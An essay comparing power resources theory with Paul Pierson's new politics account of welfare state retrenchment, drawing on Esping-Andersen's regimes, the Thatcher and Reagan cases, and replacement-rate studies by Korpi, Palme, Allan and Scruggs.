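# Power resources theory versus Pierson's new politics: does welfare survive labour's declining leverage?

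## How organised labour was said to build welfare states

A welfare state protects its residents against the hardships of old age, illness, unemployment and poverty. Most rich democracies do this through a similar handful of programmes. Public pensions pay people after they retire, and public health care covers the cost of treatment. Unemployment, sickness and work accident insurance replace part of the wages of people who have lost a job, are too ill to work or have been injured at work. Means-tested aid goes only to people who can show that they have little money. Countries differ widely in how much these programmes pay, for how long and to whom.

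Power resources theory is the view that the strength of unions and left parties largely explains those differences. The sociologists Walter Korpi, John Stephens and Gøsta Esping-Andersen developed it from the late 1970s, with Scandinavia as their first case. *Power Resources Theory* (Campillo and Sola, 2020) describes two established positions they were arguing against. One group of scholars saw the welfare state as a by-product of industrial growth, whoever governed, while structural Marxists saw it as a way to keep capitalism stable. Neither view could explain why equally rich capitalist countries had built such different systems.

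If workers won their benefits through bargaining power, they might lose them when that power goes, and unions have since shrunk in much of the rich world. The American political scientist Paul Pierson replied in the 1990s that cutting an established programme is a different political task from creating one. In *Four families of theories to understand welfare state change*, Ciccia ranks this objection as more fundamental than the other criticisms of power resources theory.

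### From labour power to social rights

Power resources are the means by which actors can reward or punish one another. In the labour market, these are chiefly capital and labour power, meaning a person's capacity to work. *Power Resources and Employer-Centered Approaches in Explanations of Welfare States* (Korpi 2006) starts from the fact that owners can sell or hand over capital, but people cannot hand over their own capacity to work. A few people can therefore accumulate a great deal of capital, while labour power stays dispersed among millions. This usually makes a single employee weaker than an employer. Both sides can organise, but employees gain much more from it.

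Korpi adds that unemployment, illness, work accidents and poverty are spread unevenly across classes, and that the people most exposed to them tend to have the fewest private means of coping. In Sweden in 1990, the unemployment rate among unskilled workers was more than four times that of higher salaried employees. People with capital and secure jobs can insure themselves privately and would rather keep taxes low, so they prefer to leave distribution to markets. People who live from their labour have reason to move it into politics, where votes count rather than money, and they do this through unions and left parties.

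Strikes are a poor measure of labour's strength, because a movement that can win in parliament has less need of them. Until the early 1930s Sweden lost more working days to strikes and lockouts, relative to its labour force, than any other country. The Social Democrats took office in 1932 and stayed in power, and Sweden became known for industrial peace. Power resources scholars therefore count votes, seats, years of left government and union density, the share of employees who belong to a union.

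The last step in the argument is that welfare benefits strengthen the labour movement that won them. In *The Three Worlds of Welfare Capitalism* (1990), Esping-Andersen argued that workers with no income except wages have to compete with one another, which makes them hard to organise. A decent benefit lets them hold out for a better job or a better wage. It also weakens the employer's authority and narrows the gap between workers with jobs and those without. He therefore saw the social rights that labour wins as power resources, and thought this was exactly why employers had always opposed them.

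Power resources theory allows both labour and business to gain from a settlement, though Korpi complains that critics have repeatedly read it as zero-sum. In his account of the Swedish settlement of the 1930s, workers got full employment and business got good conditions for investment, and the balance of power between them shaped the terms.

### Esping-Andersen's three regimes

Earlier researchers had mostly compared welfare states by how much they spent. Esping-Andersen thought this misleading. British social spending rose under Margaret Thatcher, for example, almost entirely because unemployment was so high. "It is difficult to imagine that anyone struggled for spending per se," he wrote. He proposed looking at decommodification, the degree to which people can keep an acceptable living standard without selling their labour. A programme does little to decommodify if its benefits are so small,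 short or humiliating to claim that all but the most desperate take whatever work they can find. Legislators designed the nineteenth-century poor laws to have this effect.

He scored 18 countries on their pensions, sickness benefits and unemployment benefits as of 1980. Programmes earned points for features such as a short contribution record, a short wait for the first payment and a long period of payment. He gave double weight to benefit size relative to normal earnings, then adjusted the result for the share of people covered. The countries fell roughly into three groups, which matched three types of welfare state, or regimes.

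In a liberal regime, such as the United States, means-tested aid and modest insurance mainly serve people on low incomes, and the state encourages everyone else to buy private protection. In a conservative regime, such as Germany, social insurance is more substantial but depends on occupation and past contributions, which preserves differences of rank. The state also expects families to provide much of the care. In a social democratic regime, such as Sweden, manual workers and the middle class belong to the same universal system, with benefits high enough that better-off people have little reason to leave.

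| Country and regime | Pensions | Sickness | Unemployment | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (liberal) | 7.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 | 13.8 |
| Germany (conservative) | 8.5 | 11.3 | 7.9 | 27.7 |
| Sweden (social democratic) | 17.0 | 15.0 | 7.1 | 39.1 |
| Mean of 18 countries | 10.7 | 9.2 | 7.1 | 27.2 |

These are Esping-Andersen's published scores (his American total is slightly lower than the sum of its parts). Sweden scored higher than the United States on pensions and sickness pay, but the two countries were level on unemployment benefits. Swedish labour had fought unemployment by trying to keep people in work, and Esping-Andersen judged that the social democratic regime depended entirely on full employment because it needed many taxpayers and few claimants.

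Feminist scholars pointed to a gap in the measure of decommodification. As Campillo and Sola explain, it assumes that a person already has a full-time job to be freed from. Many women did not, and gaining access to paid work could itself make them more independent. Esping-Andersen later added a measure of how far public policy reduces people's reliance on their families.

The strength of the left explained only about 40 per cent of the variation in the combined scores. Esping-Andersen attributed much of the rest to a country's history and class coalitions. Workers in the traditional sense have hardly ever been a majority of voters, so labour parties needed allies. In Sweden and Norway they found them among small farmers, who backed welfare and full employment in return for price subsidies. Austria's labour movement was similarly strong, but conservatives had captured the countryside, and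 the outcome was different.

After the Second World War the critical allies were white-collar employees. Sweden and Norway won them over by adding an earnings-related layer to the flat-rate public pension. Britain kept its public benefits modest, and better-off people turned to private and occupational schemes. Konrad Adenauer, the conservative German chancellor, secured middle-class loyalty in 1957 with pensions that restored differences of status. Esping-Andersen concluded that the structure of such coalitions mattered much more than the power resources of any single class.

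A simple version of the theory struggles to explain Adenauer's reform, or why Bismarck's conservative government introduced the first German social insurance in the 1880s. Korpi answers that conservatives were responding to labour. Bismarck wanted to contain a rising socialist movement, and Catholic parties later had to compete with socialists for workers' votes. Statistical work fits this reading fairly well. Huber and Stephens, in *Revisiting van Kersbergen's contrast of Christian democratic vs. social democratic social policy*, found that long periods of left government and of Christian democratic government were both associated with more generous pensions, sickness pay and unemployment benefits. With the party in government and other factors held constant, union density had no clear association with the generosity of these benefits. Unions may matter mainly through the governments they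 help to elect, or union density and party government may overlap too much for their effects to be separated.

In the same study, Huber and Stephens add up each party family's share of government from 1945 onwards. This total can stop growing but cannot fall, so it is a better measure of what labour once achieved than of what it can do now. This makes the study less useful for understanding labour's decline.

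### The case for employers, and Korpi's reply

From the 1990s, some scholars questioned whether employers had opposed the welfare state at all. Swenson's *Capitalists against Markets* (2002) compared Sweden with the United States and argued that reformers sought support from employers as well as from workers. The book's publisher describes Sweden's Social Democrats as "kicking in capitalists' open doors".

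The political scientists Peter Hall and David Soskice supplied a more general reason why employers might support a welfare state. *Varieties of Capitalism*, a volume they edited in 2001, contrasts liberal market economies, such as the United States and Britain, with coordinated market economies, such as Germany and Sweden, where firms, unions and other bodies settle more between them outside the market. One chapter, *Social Protection and the Formation of Skills*, by Estevez-Abe, Iversen and Soskice, ties the difference to training. Some skills are useful to any employer, but others have value only in one industry or firm, and workers who spend years acquiring them could find the investment worthless if they lose their jobs. Employers who need such skills can promise security, but workers have little reason to trust a promise that a firm may break in the next recession. Government can make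 the promise credible by protecting jobs, which suits skills specific to one firm. Generous unemployment benefits matter more for industry-specific skills, since they let a toolmaker wait for another toolmaking job instead of taking the first job on offer. On this account, employers in coordinated economies have their own reasons to want a welfare state.

In his 2006 article, Korpi replies to both versions and distinguishes three roles. Protagonists put an extension of social rights on the agenda because they want it. Consenters accept it later, perhaps after winning changes, because they fear the voters or expect to lose. Antagonists keep opposing it. Employers who sign a final compromise may be consenters, so their signature is little evidence of what they would have chosen freely. Korpi accuses Swenson of circular reasoning for inferring employers' preferences from what they accepted and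 then using those preferences to explain the legislation.

Much of Korpi's evidence comes from his opponents. Swenson wrote in 1991 that employers "were rarely the initiating or driving force" in either country. Isabela Mares, who studied France and Germany with the skills argument in mind, also concluded that employers did not set the agenda. On Sweden, Korpi draws on historians' work in business archives. From 1933 to 1953 the heads of the five largest multinationals ran an informal Directors' Club that tried to organise opposition to the Social Democratic government. Employers also secretly channelled money to the Conservative and Liberal parties, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they were open to welfare reform.

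Korpi also compares when each programme was introduced and how much it paid. If employers had promoted welfare to protect skills, unemployment insurance should have come early and paid well. If they cared more about profits, they should have resisted it, because it raises the lowest wage at which an unemployed person will take a job. In the European countries Korpi examined, work accident insurance usually came first, while unemployment insurance usually came last and never came first. Benefit levels in the coordinated economies followed the same order, measured by the net replacement rate, which is a benefit after tax as a share of the after-tax wage it replaces. Between 1950 and 1990, this rate averaged 71 per cent for work accidents, 65 for sickness and 47 for unemployment. The liberal economies averaged 31 per cent for unemployment. The skills argument could help explain this difference,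 though Korpi attributes it to left and Catholic parties.

Korpi is more convincing about who started these programmes. But Estevez-Abe and colleagues had written that theirs was "not a study of origins", and employers may come to value a programme they once fought. Where firms and skilled workers have both invested in specialised skills, Estevez-Abe and colleagues expect them to ally in favour of the relevant protection, even if this reduces job opportunities for low-skilled workers. Where business has no common interest in such skills, they expect it to defend none of that protection. Iversen and Soskice (2015) later narrowed the claim. They argue that governments maintain insurance for advanced sectors because the economy needs it, while redistribution towards low-skilled workers remains a matter of party conflict. They also suggest that coalitions that help those workers may be harder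 to form just as collective bargaining covers fewer of them.

### What should happen when labour weakens

Korpi argues that large changes in labour's disadvantage shift the whole range of feasible policies left or right. In Sweden, the range moved left after 1932. The Conservative Party lost almost half its vote share between 1930 and 1944, stopped resisting costly reforms and supported a large increase in pensions in 1946.

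The same reasoning should apply in reverse when labour weakens. Employers who consented to a programme because strong unions and a secure left government had closed off the alternatives would regain those alternatives. Parties of the centre and right would have less to fear from proposing retrenchment, meaning cuts to social benefits or changes that move provision towards means-testing or private supply. Retrenchment would then weaken labour further, since workers with poorer benefits depend more on their next wage and are harder to organise. Korpi argues that class makes some outcomes more likely, not certain, so one country that kept its benefits would not refute him, but a general decline in labour's strength without general retrenchment would be a serious problem for his theory.

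In 1990 Esping-Andersen wrote that a theory of welfare-state growth "should also be able to understand its retrenchment or decline". He noticed that hostility to the welfare state over the previous decade had generally been weakest where spending was highest. He argued that this was because the Scandinavian and German systems had won the loyalty of the middle class, while those of the United States, Canada and increasingly Britain depended on a small and politically weak group. It follows that the loss of union strength should do most damage in liberal regimes, and probably to the benefits that only poor people claim. A middle-class coalition might protect other benefits for some time after the unions that helped to build the coalition had shrunk.

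Korpi describes how Sweden's parliament passed an earnings-related supplementary pension by a single vote in 1959, despite opposition from employers and the parties of the right. The Conservatives campaigned the next year to dismantle it and lost badly, and middle-class voters came to value the scheme. But Swedish labour was still strong in 1960, so we can't tell from this case whether those voters would have been enough to protect the pension without it.

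## Why Pierson expected welfare programmes to outlast strong unions

Britain and the United States in the 1980s offered a better test of whether a welfare state can survive without strong labour. Unions weakened in both countries, and Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan saw social programmes as a major cause of poor economic performance. In *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), Pierson examined what their governments did to pensions, housing and income support, and concluded that most programmes were battered but intact. He extended the argument to Germany and Sweden in *The New Politics of the Welfare State* (1996). His view that cuts follow political rules of their own is usually called new politics, after the 1996 title.

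### Why benefits are hard to take away

A government can claim credit for introducing a pension, but when it cuts one it mostly tries to avoid blame, because the losses are concentrated and the gains are diffuse. Pensioners notice a smaller payment, while each taxpayer saves only a little and may never connect the saving with the cut. People with a lot at stake are also more likely to organise. In Pierson's example, dairy farmers have far more reason to organise over a subsidy than shoppers who pay a few cents more because of it.

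Even if the losses and gains were equal, Pierson would expect the losers to react more strongly than the winners. In psychology experiments, people take greater risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. American election studies similarly found that dislike of a candidate did more than approval to make people vote or desert their usual party.

Programmes also produce organisations that defend them. The recipients and providers of a programme form its beneficiary constituency and have a stake in keeping it. The American Association of Retired Persons, chartered in 1958, attracted members by selling health insurance that filled gaps in public provision. By the late 1980s it had 28 million members and a staff of 1,300, more than 100 of whom worked on legislation. Pierson cites an estimate that in many countries almost half of the electorate received a benefit or a wage from the welfare state,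 counting education workers.

Pierson's argument relies on policy feedback, the way an existing policy changes the interests, groups and rules that shape later policy. This is where it departs most clearly from power resources theory. Unions and left parties may have won the programmes, but pensioners and patients can now defend them without much help. Public-sector unions still matter on this account, mainly because they protect jobs in particular services. Unorganised recipients can matter too, because an opposition party can campaign on their losses.

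Existing programmes also continue unless someone changes the law, and major changes usually need the consent of several parties or institutions. Where power is centralised, as in Britain, a government can pass cuts more easily, but voters also know whom to blame. A benefit loses this advantage if it does not rise with prices, because inflation then cuts its value without any change in the law. The main American cash benefit for poor families lost value this way, more under Jimmy Carter than under Reagan.

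Pensions illustrate path dependence, the tendency of an arrangement to become harder to reverse the longer people have adapted to it. Most public pensions are pay-as-you-go, so today's workers pay for today's pensioners and expect the next generation to do the same for them. If a government replaced such a scheme with private savings, one generation would pay twice, because it would have to save for its own retirement while still paying for existing pensioners. The problem gets worse as a scheme matures and more people build up claims on it.

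Governments can still cut programmes through blame avoidance, which means designing or timing cuts so that voters do not notice them or cannot tell who is responsible. They can change the formula for annual increases so that a benefit falls behind a little each year, or delay a cut so that it takes effect after they leave office. They can also spare some recipients or compensate people who might otherwise protest. Pierson expected cuts mainly where a programme's design allowed these methods.

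### Thatcher's Britain

Few labour movements lost as much power as quickly as Britain's. Union density fell from over 55 per cent in 1979 to 35 per cent in 1993. The Conservatives won four elections in a row, and the political system left them few obstacles in parliament. They rewrote industrial relations law and sold off state industries. If the welfare state had depended on the same balance of power, it should have shrunk sharply too.

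Pierson uses figures from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. He adds income transfers to "merit goods" (chiefly education, health care and housing) and measures the total against trend GDP, an estimate of national output that smooths out booms and recessions.

| British spending as % of trend GDP | 1979 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 5.5 | 5.0 |
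| Health | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| Housing and other | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Income transfers | 12.5 | 13.4 |
| Total (rounded separately) | 26.1 | 25.6 |

Steady total spending is weak evidence by itself that welfare programmes have survived. Pierson shared Esping-Andersen's distrust of spending figures, and added that cuts scheduled for later do not appear in current budgets. He therefore also examined how programme rules had changed, and found large differences between programmes.

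Council housing, which local authorities rented out, shrank considerably. In 1980 the government gave tenants of at least three years the right to buy their homes at a discount of up to 50 per cent, which it later raised. Tenants bought almost 1.5 million homes over the decade, about a fifth of the stock, while the government cut subsidies for those who kept renting. Unlike most cuts, these changes gave a large and immediate gain to many of the people with most reason to defend the programme. The losers included people who might need a council home in future, who could hardly organise to defend council housing before they needed it.

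The government began its pension changes with the flat-rate Basic Pension. Until 1980 this had risen each year with prices or earnings, whichever grew faster, but after that it rose only with prices. Since earnings usually grow faster, pensioners gradually fell behind workers. By 1988 a married pensioner received £65.90 a week instead of the £79.90 due under the old rule, yet the government could still say it had protected the pension against inflation. The Basic Pension was universal and decades old, so this case suggests that maturity protects a programme from abolition better than from slow erosion.

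The State Earnings-Related Pension Scheme (SERPS) was a second layer that dated only from 1975. In 1985 the government proposed to abolish it and make people save through private schemes instead. Unions objected, but so did the Confederation of British Industry and the insurers who ran private pensions. Employers and workers would have had to fund the new pensions while still paying for existing pensioners. The government kept SERPS but cut the benefits, phasing the cuts in from 2000, and gave people a financial bonus for leaving the scheme. Official projections of spending on SERPS in 2021 fell from £16.4 billion to £7.1 billion.

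Pierson attributes this partial success to the scheme's design and to how new it was. Few people had yet built up large entitlements, and many workers had already opted out for an employer's pension. Britain also had no pensioners' organisation comparable to the American one. John Major, then a junior minister, warned parliament that with every year of delay people were "clocking up expensive rights which must be honoured in the future".

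The National Health Service offered no such openings. Everyone was entitled to use it, and when ministers explored privatisation, the public outcry gave the Labour Party its best issue of the decade. Expanding private health care would have required costly subsidies, and private care was worse value for money than the NHS. The government repeatedly backed away from fundamental change and promised voters that the service was safe.

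### The United States, Germany and Sweden

Reagan had his main successes in his first year, when he cut unemployment insurance, low-income housing and aid to poor families. States shared responsibility for unemployment insurance and family aid and made many of the cuts themselves, which helped Reagan avoid blame. His 1981 proposal to cut Social Security, the public pension, would have reduced benefits for new early retirees by 25 per cent within months, and the Senate voted 96–0 to oppose "precipitous" cuts.

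Two years later the pension fund had almost run out of money, and Republicans and Democrats agreed on a rescue that included gradually raising the retirement age to 67. Pierson cites a projection that the pension of a low earner retiring at 65 would fall from 63.8 per cent of previous earnings in 1985 to 51 per cent in 2030. So even in one of the best-defended American programmes, these workers' pensions would shrink by a fifth relative to their wages, though the cut would be gradual and bipartisan.

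Governments in Germany and Sweden also sought agreement. Germany's 1989 pension reform trimmed benefits and raised the retirement age with the support of every party except the Greens, and Germany later introduced public insurance for long-term care. Sweden was under much more pressure, as unemployment rose from 3 per cent in 1989 to over 12 per cent in 1993. A centre-right coalition lowered unemployment benefits from 90 to 80 per cent of earnings, but it negotiated its crisis measures with the Social Democrats and the unions and kept the structure of the system. These cases are weaker evidence on whether welfare survives labour's decline, because German unions had kept most of their organisational strength and Swedish unions were still strong enough for a centre-right government to want their consent.

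### The exceptions Pierson allowed

Pierson credits power resources theory with considerable success in explaining why welfare states grew differently across countries in the three decades after the Second World War. In his book he also concedes that unions and left parties might have looked more important if he had compared the United States with Sweden. But he objects to inferring from the theory that welfare states will shrink as unions and left parties weaken.

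Pierson makes an exception for benefits that have no organised defenders except unions. His example is unemployment insurance, where he writes that labour's decline "presented immediate problems". The book lists it among the programmes that both Thatcher and Reagan cut extensively. Pierson still thought the danger was easy to exaggerate, because in 12 of 20 countries unemployment benefits replaced a larger share of previous income in 1991 than they had on average in either the 1970s or the 1980s. But that pattern is compatible with heavy cuts in countries where labour had lost a great deal of power, as power resources theory would predict.

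Means-tested programmes did not consistently fare worse than universal ones in the four countries, so Pierson also disputes the common view that benefits for the poor are the easiest to cut. He suggests that cutting these benefits saves little money, and that conservatives object most to the expensive programmes that also serve the middle class.

Pierson expects deeper cuts when a government has electoral slack, meaning it can lose some votes and stay in office, as Thatcher could while her opponents were divided. A budget crisis also makes cuts easier, because the government can present them as a way of saving the welfare state. But the government usually needs the opposition's cooperation to make the crisis believable, which limits how far it can go. Cuts are also more likely where voters will find them hard to see or to trace to a decision.

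A government can also make later cuts easier, for example by reducing taxes so that its successors have less to spend. Pierson calls this systemic retrenchment, and he counts weakening the groups that support the welfare state, such as unions, as another form of it. His framework therefore allows that weaker unions could make cuts easier in later decades, although he found that other supporters had remained strong through the 1980s.

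### Later tests and readings

In *Was Pierson right?*, Podestà (2018) used the synthetic control method to try to estimate what would have happened in Britain and the United States under governments other than Thatcher's and Reagan's. For each country, he constructed a weighted average of other rich countries that had followed a similar path up to 1979, then compared the real country with this synthetic one during the 1980s. For overall benefit generosity, the synthetic Britain was 57 per cent Austria, with smaller shares of Canada, Norway and Japan. He made these comparisons for six outcomes: social security spending per person, government revenue, union density, and the generosity of pensions, unemployment benefits and social insurance overall.

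Podestà tested whether the gaps between the real countries and their synthetic versions were unusually large by running the same calculation for the 15 comparison countries, as if they too had elected a Thatcher or a Reagan. Only the gaps for British pension generosity and union density stood out, with both measures ending the decade well below their synthetic counterparts. He concludes that Pierson was basically right about the resilience of the British and American welfare states.

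The results are less clear than that. Britain ended the period with an overall generosity score of 26.2, about a sixth below synthetic Britain's 31.5. Podestà does not count this gap as significant, because several comparison countries had larger gaps relative to the method's error in reproducing their earlier scores. He also advises caution about this measure because synthetic Britain matched the real country poorly before 1980. But a test with so few countries can easily miss a real effect. It can also suggest an effect where there is none. Britain ranked second on both pensions and union density, and a country picked at random would rank first or second about one time in eight. The data end in 1990, before the SERPS cuts took effect. The study also estimates the effect of having Thatcher in office, not the effect of weaker unions.

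Jensen, Wenzelburger and Zohlnhöfer (2019), in *Dismantling the Welfare State? after Twenty-five years*, argue that later scholars reduced Pierson's subtle book to two claims, that welfare states hardly ever change and that it no longer matters which party governs. They suspect that many readers relied on his later, shorter articles, including the one from 1996. The book explains at length how governments got cuts through, and it treats each programme as having its own politics. It also takes for granted that parties differ, since Thatcher and Reagan wanted cuts that their opponents did not. If this reading is right, evidence of large cuts alone does not refute the book.

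Jensen and colleagues are more doubtful about Pierson's view of voters. Several studies have found that voters do not systematically punish governments for cutting welfare. Many people accept some cuts for the sake of the economy, or vote on other issues. Jensen and colleagues respond, however, that these studies could not account for blame avoidance, and that politicians have mostly behaved as if they expected punishment.

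This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the theory hard to test. One can attribute a programme's survival to its defenders, and cuts that lose a government no votes to skilful blame avoidance. A sharper test is whether benefits fell further where unions and left parties were weaker, because Pierson saw little correlation between labour's losses and the size of the cuts.

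## What the record of benefit cuts since 1975 shows

To test whether benefits fell further where labour was weaker, researchers need to know what claimants receive. Public spending is the easiest figure to find, but it can rise while benefits fall. Suppose that 5 workers in every 100 are unemployed and each receives 60 per cent of the average wage. Their benefits cost as much as three average wages. If the number of claimants doubles to 10 and the government lowers the benefit to 40 per cent, spending rises by a third, to four average wages, even though each claimant receives a third less.

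Clayton and Pontusson (1998), in *Welfare-State Retrenchment Revisited*, raised this problem with Pierson's spending figures and divided social spending by the number of people likely to need it. In Sweden, real spending per elderly or unemployed person grew by 5.7 per cent a year between 1960 and 1980, but by only 0.8 per cent a year between 1980 and 1993. Growth also slowed sharply in Germany and the United States. In Britain it slowed much less, from 3.1 to 2.5 per cent, which is surprising for the Thatcher years. Clayton and Pontusson suggest that a growing share of British spending went to people who were not poor. If so, even this improved measure is a poor guide to what someone who lost a job would receive.

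The net replacement rate, which is a worker's after-tax benefit as a share of their after-tax wage, is a closer measure. *Political Partisanship and Welfare State Reform in Advanced Industrial Societies* (Allan and Scruggs 2004) gives the example of a single Danish worker in 1999 who took home 152,999 kroner a year on an average production worker's wage. Danish law set unemployment benefit at 90 per cent of earnings but capped it, so the benefit came to 143,520 kroner over a full year. Tax and contributions reduced that to 95,307 kroner, a net replacement rate of 62 per cent. Using the benefit before tax and contributions would have given 94 per cent.

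### How far benefits fell

In *New Politics and Class Politics in the Context of Austerity and Globalization* (2003), Korpi and Palme used replacement rates from 18 countries between 1975 and 1995 to challenge Pierson's claim that welfare states had mostly survived. They found that the long rise in social rights had turned into a decline, with significant retrenchment in several countries. Party politics still mattered after they allowed for economic conditions, globalisation and constitutional obstacles to new laws.

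Korpi and Palme's data came at five-year intervals, which makes it hard to match a cut to the government that made it. Allan and Scruggs compiled annual replacement rates for 1975 to 1999, again for 18 countries. They averaged the rates for a single worker and for a worker with two children and a spouse without a job. By 1999, unemployment replacement rates in 11 of the 18 countries were five points or more below their highest level since 1975, and in eight of those they were at least ten points below. Sick pay had fallen by more than five points from its peak in 11 of the 17 countries with a national scheme.

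| Net replacement rate for unemployment (%) | 1975 | Highest, 1975–99 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 62.5 | 62.5 (1975) | 32 |
| Ireland | 61.5 | 72 (1979) | 42.5 |
| United States | 63 | 67.5 (1984) | 57.5 |
| Germany | 69 | 69 (1983) | 65.5 |
| Sweden | 79 | 86.5 (1988) | 72.5 |
| Norway | 54 | 71 (1982) | 70 |
| Austria | 37.5 | 66 (1987) | 64 |

Britain's unemployment replacement rate fell from 48 to 30 per cent between 1980 and 1989, while the average for the 18 countries rose slightly, from 60.8 to 61.9. British sick pay fell almost as far. The Thatcher years were therefore much harsher for people out of work than steady total spending had suggested. But Britain's unemployment replacement rate had already dropped by more than 14 points between 1975 and 1980, when unions were strong and Labour was in office for most of the period. Power resources theory does not easily explain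 that earlier drop.

The countries also moved in different directions. Unemployment benefits in Austria, Finland, France, Italy and Norway were all at least 15 percentage points higher in 1999 than in 1975. The simple average across the 18 countries rose from about 58 per cent to about 60 per cent over the same period. Rates became more alike because several countries with low benefits raised them while many with high benefits cut them. Allan and Scruggs see this as evidence against path dependence, since countries did not simply stay on the course they started on.

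### Whether it mattered who governed

Allan and Scruggs next tested whether the parties in government helped explain yearly changes in benefits. They split the period at each country's recession, usually in the early 1980s, and controlled for growth, unemployment, budget deficits, trade and other influences. Before the recession, all-left governments raised unemployment replacement rates about three points a year faster than all-right governments. Afterwards, left parties no longer had a clear effect, but right parties did. The yearly change in unemployment replacement rates was about 1.5 points lower under all-right governments than under governments with no right-wing parties, and the difference for sick pay was about two points.

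At 1.5 points a year, the effect would total about six points over a four-year term, though probably somewhat less in practice, because in their model rates tend to recover partly after a fall. An effect this large is hard to reconcile with the view that parties had stopped mattering. Pierson's 1994 book did not make that claim, so it is easier to square with the result.

The study tests party government more directly than union strength, because its model does not include union density. The nearest substitute is corporatism, the degree to which unions, employers and government coordinate wages and policy. More corporatist countries cut less in the main version of the model, but this result was not stable when Allan and Scruggs changed the other variables. Therefore, we can't tell whether two countries with similar governments treated unemployed people differently because one had stronger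 unions.

Public opinion may also explain part of the party effect. Lindvall and Rueda (2018) warn that it would be a serious mistake to leave changes in opinion out of this kind of research. If voters turn against taxes, they may elect right-wing parties and also make cuts safer for any government, so a model that omits opinion would overstate the parties' effect. Negri (2020) examined 19 OECD countries from 1985 to 2011 and found that a government's left-right position affected social and labour market policy in the long run but not in the short run, when economic conditions prevailed. Bergman (2024) observes that recent studies have challenged the older expectation that left parties respond more to people with below-average incomes.

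### Pierson's reply

Pierson (2011), in *The Welfare State Over the Very Long Run*, used Scruggs's data for 1971 to 2002 and reached a very different conclusion. Average union density in OECD countries fell from 34 per cent in 1975 to under 18 per cent in 2008. If power resources theory were right, a fall this large should have led to deep benefit cuts. Pierson examined 54 programmes, covering pensions, sickness benefits and unemployment benefits in 18 countries. Only six paid couples a replacement rate at least ten points lower than in the early 1970s: German pensions, British and Dutch sickness benefits, and British, Danish and Dutch unemployment benefits.

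Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of starting point. Korpi and Palme measured from each programme's peak and found that 13 of the 54 had fallen by ten points or more. Pierson thinks this makes retrenchment too easy to find. The Irish pension for a couple, for example, replaced 40 per cent of the wage in 1971, 58 per cent in 1990 and 53 per cent in 2002. It had fallen from its peak but was still much more generous than in 1971. The choice affects Allan and Scruggs's figures just as much. In their data, only Belgium, Ireland and Britain had unemployment benefits in 1999 at least ten points below the 1975 level.

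Peak benefit levels are a reasonable baseline for judging whether governments had begun to cut, and many had. The early 1970s are a better baseline for judging whether they had undone the post-war expansion, and on that question the evidence favours Pierson. Between 1950 and 1980 the pension replacement rate rose from 27 to 89 per cent in Sweden, from 39 to 67 in the United States and from 28 to 50 in Britain. No reversal on that scale had happened by 2002, even though average union density had fallen a long way. Programmes had also come to cover more people in most countries.

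As Pierson acknowledges, the data, like spending figures, leave out pension cuts that have yet to take effect. In *Lower unemployment benefits and old-age pensions is a major setback*, Nelson (2017) argues that the decline in Sweden went further than many foreign researchers noticed. So the figures are better evidence that pensions survived the first three decades of austerity than that they will survive the next three.

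### Where the two sides agree

Unemployment and sickness benefits accounted for ten of the 13 large falls from the peak and five of the six large falls since the early 1970s. Power resources theorists would expect this, because both benefits strengthen workers against employers.

Pierson expects the same pattern because these benefits have few organised defenders except unions. Most people hope to retire, but few plan on becoming unemployed, and those who lose their jobs are rarely able to organise by the time they claim benefits. The two theories make nearly the same prediction about these programmes, and the evidence broadly supports it.

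Pensions and health care, which typically account for about 80 per cent of welfare spending, have many more current and future users, and they held up better. According to figures that Clayton and Pontusson cite, the public share of health spending fell in ten of 17 countries between 1980 and 1993, but usually by only a few percentage points. In Britain it fell from 89 to 83 per cent. These programmes are the strongest evidence for new politics, because they kept most of their protection during a long decline in union membership.

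Denmark and Sweden complicate the common ground, since both cut unemployment benefits while their unions remained very strong. Pierson describes such reforms as recalibration, in which governments trimmed very high replacement rates, often with broad agreement, and did more to help people find work. *How Do Social Democrats Legitimize Cutbacks* (2025) likewise finds that Sweden's Social Democrats remained committed to the country's welfare model even when justifying budget cuts. Recalibration is a plausible description, but the term makes it easy to explain away inconvenient cases. By 1999 Sweden's replacement rate had fallen 14 points from its peak, compared with 10 in the United States, but it was still higher than the American rate had been at its peak.

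### Losing protection without a cut

Replacement rates measure what people receive if they qualify for benefits, not how many people need help or fail to qualify. Korpi (2003), in *Welfare State Regress in Western Europe*, argues that full employment was a central part of the postwar European welfare state. On this view, the return of mass unemployment from the mid-1970s was a major setback, whatever happened to benefits. Counting unemployment makes the welfare state look much less resilient, but it also makes the theories harder to compare, because Pierson was trying to explain why programmes survived.

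Falling employment can reduce welfare coverage even when the rules stay the same. In Sweden, 84 per cent of working-age people had a job in 1990, but only 73 per cent did by 1996. Sick pay and parental leave insurance were for people in work, and much of the public pension depended on past earnings. As Clayton and Pontusson point out, the number of working-age people without a job nearly doubled, and many of them ended up on means-tested aid. Fewer people were well covered by a system known for covering everyone, and this would have happened even without any change in the law.

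The American political scientist Jacob Hacker called this process policy drift, in which people lose protection because rules stay the same while the risks they face change. Inflation's erosion of American family aid is a simple case. Hacker's main example was the benefits that American employers provide voluntarily with public subsidies. As jobs and employers' practices changed, these benefits covered fewer people and became less generous, although the public rules changed little. Drift also favours people with more resources, because everyone else has no single decision to notice and oppose.

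Growing inequality has a similar effect, since a programme has to do more to keep poverty where it was. Clayton and Pontusson measure poverty as the share of people in households with less than 40 per cent of the median income. In Britain, this share rose between 1979 and 1991 from 20.0 to 25.7 per cent before taxes and benefits, and from 3.1 to 5.3 per cent after them. Benefits still lifted many people above the line, but they did not keep up with the growing need. In Sweden, poverty before taxes and benefits also rose between 1981 and 1992, but poverty after them fell from 6.0 to 3.8 per cent, so greater need does not automatically mean weaker protection if a welfare state responds to it.

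Pierson accepts that drift is a serious objection to treating stable programmes as good news. Resilient older programmes take up money that governments could otherwise spend on newer risks, such as insecure work or single parenthood. Worse, opponents may leave popular programmes alone and weaken the welfare state in other ways.

Pierson thinks this happened in the United States. From the mid-1970s employers organised much more effectively, while private-sector unions declined under labour laws designed in the 1930s. Both parties moved right on economic issues. Changes in tax, finance, corporate governance and industrial relations then helped concentrate income at the top, and about 40 per cent of income growth over three decades went to the richest 1 per cent. Social Security and Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, survived throughout. Pierson concludes that people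 "didn't, and don't, fight over programs per se".

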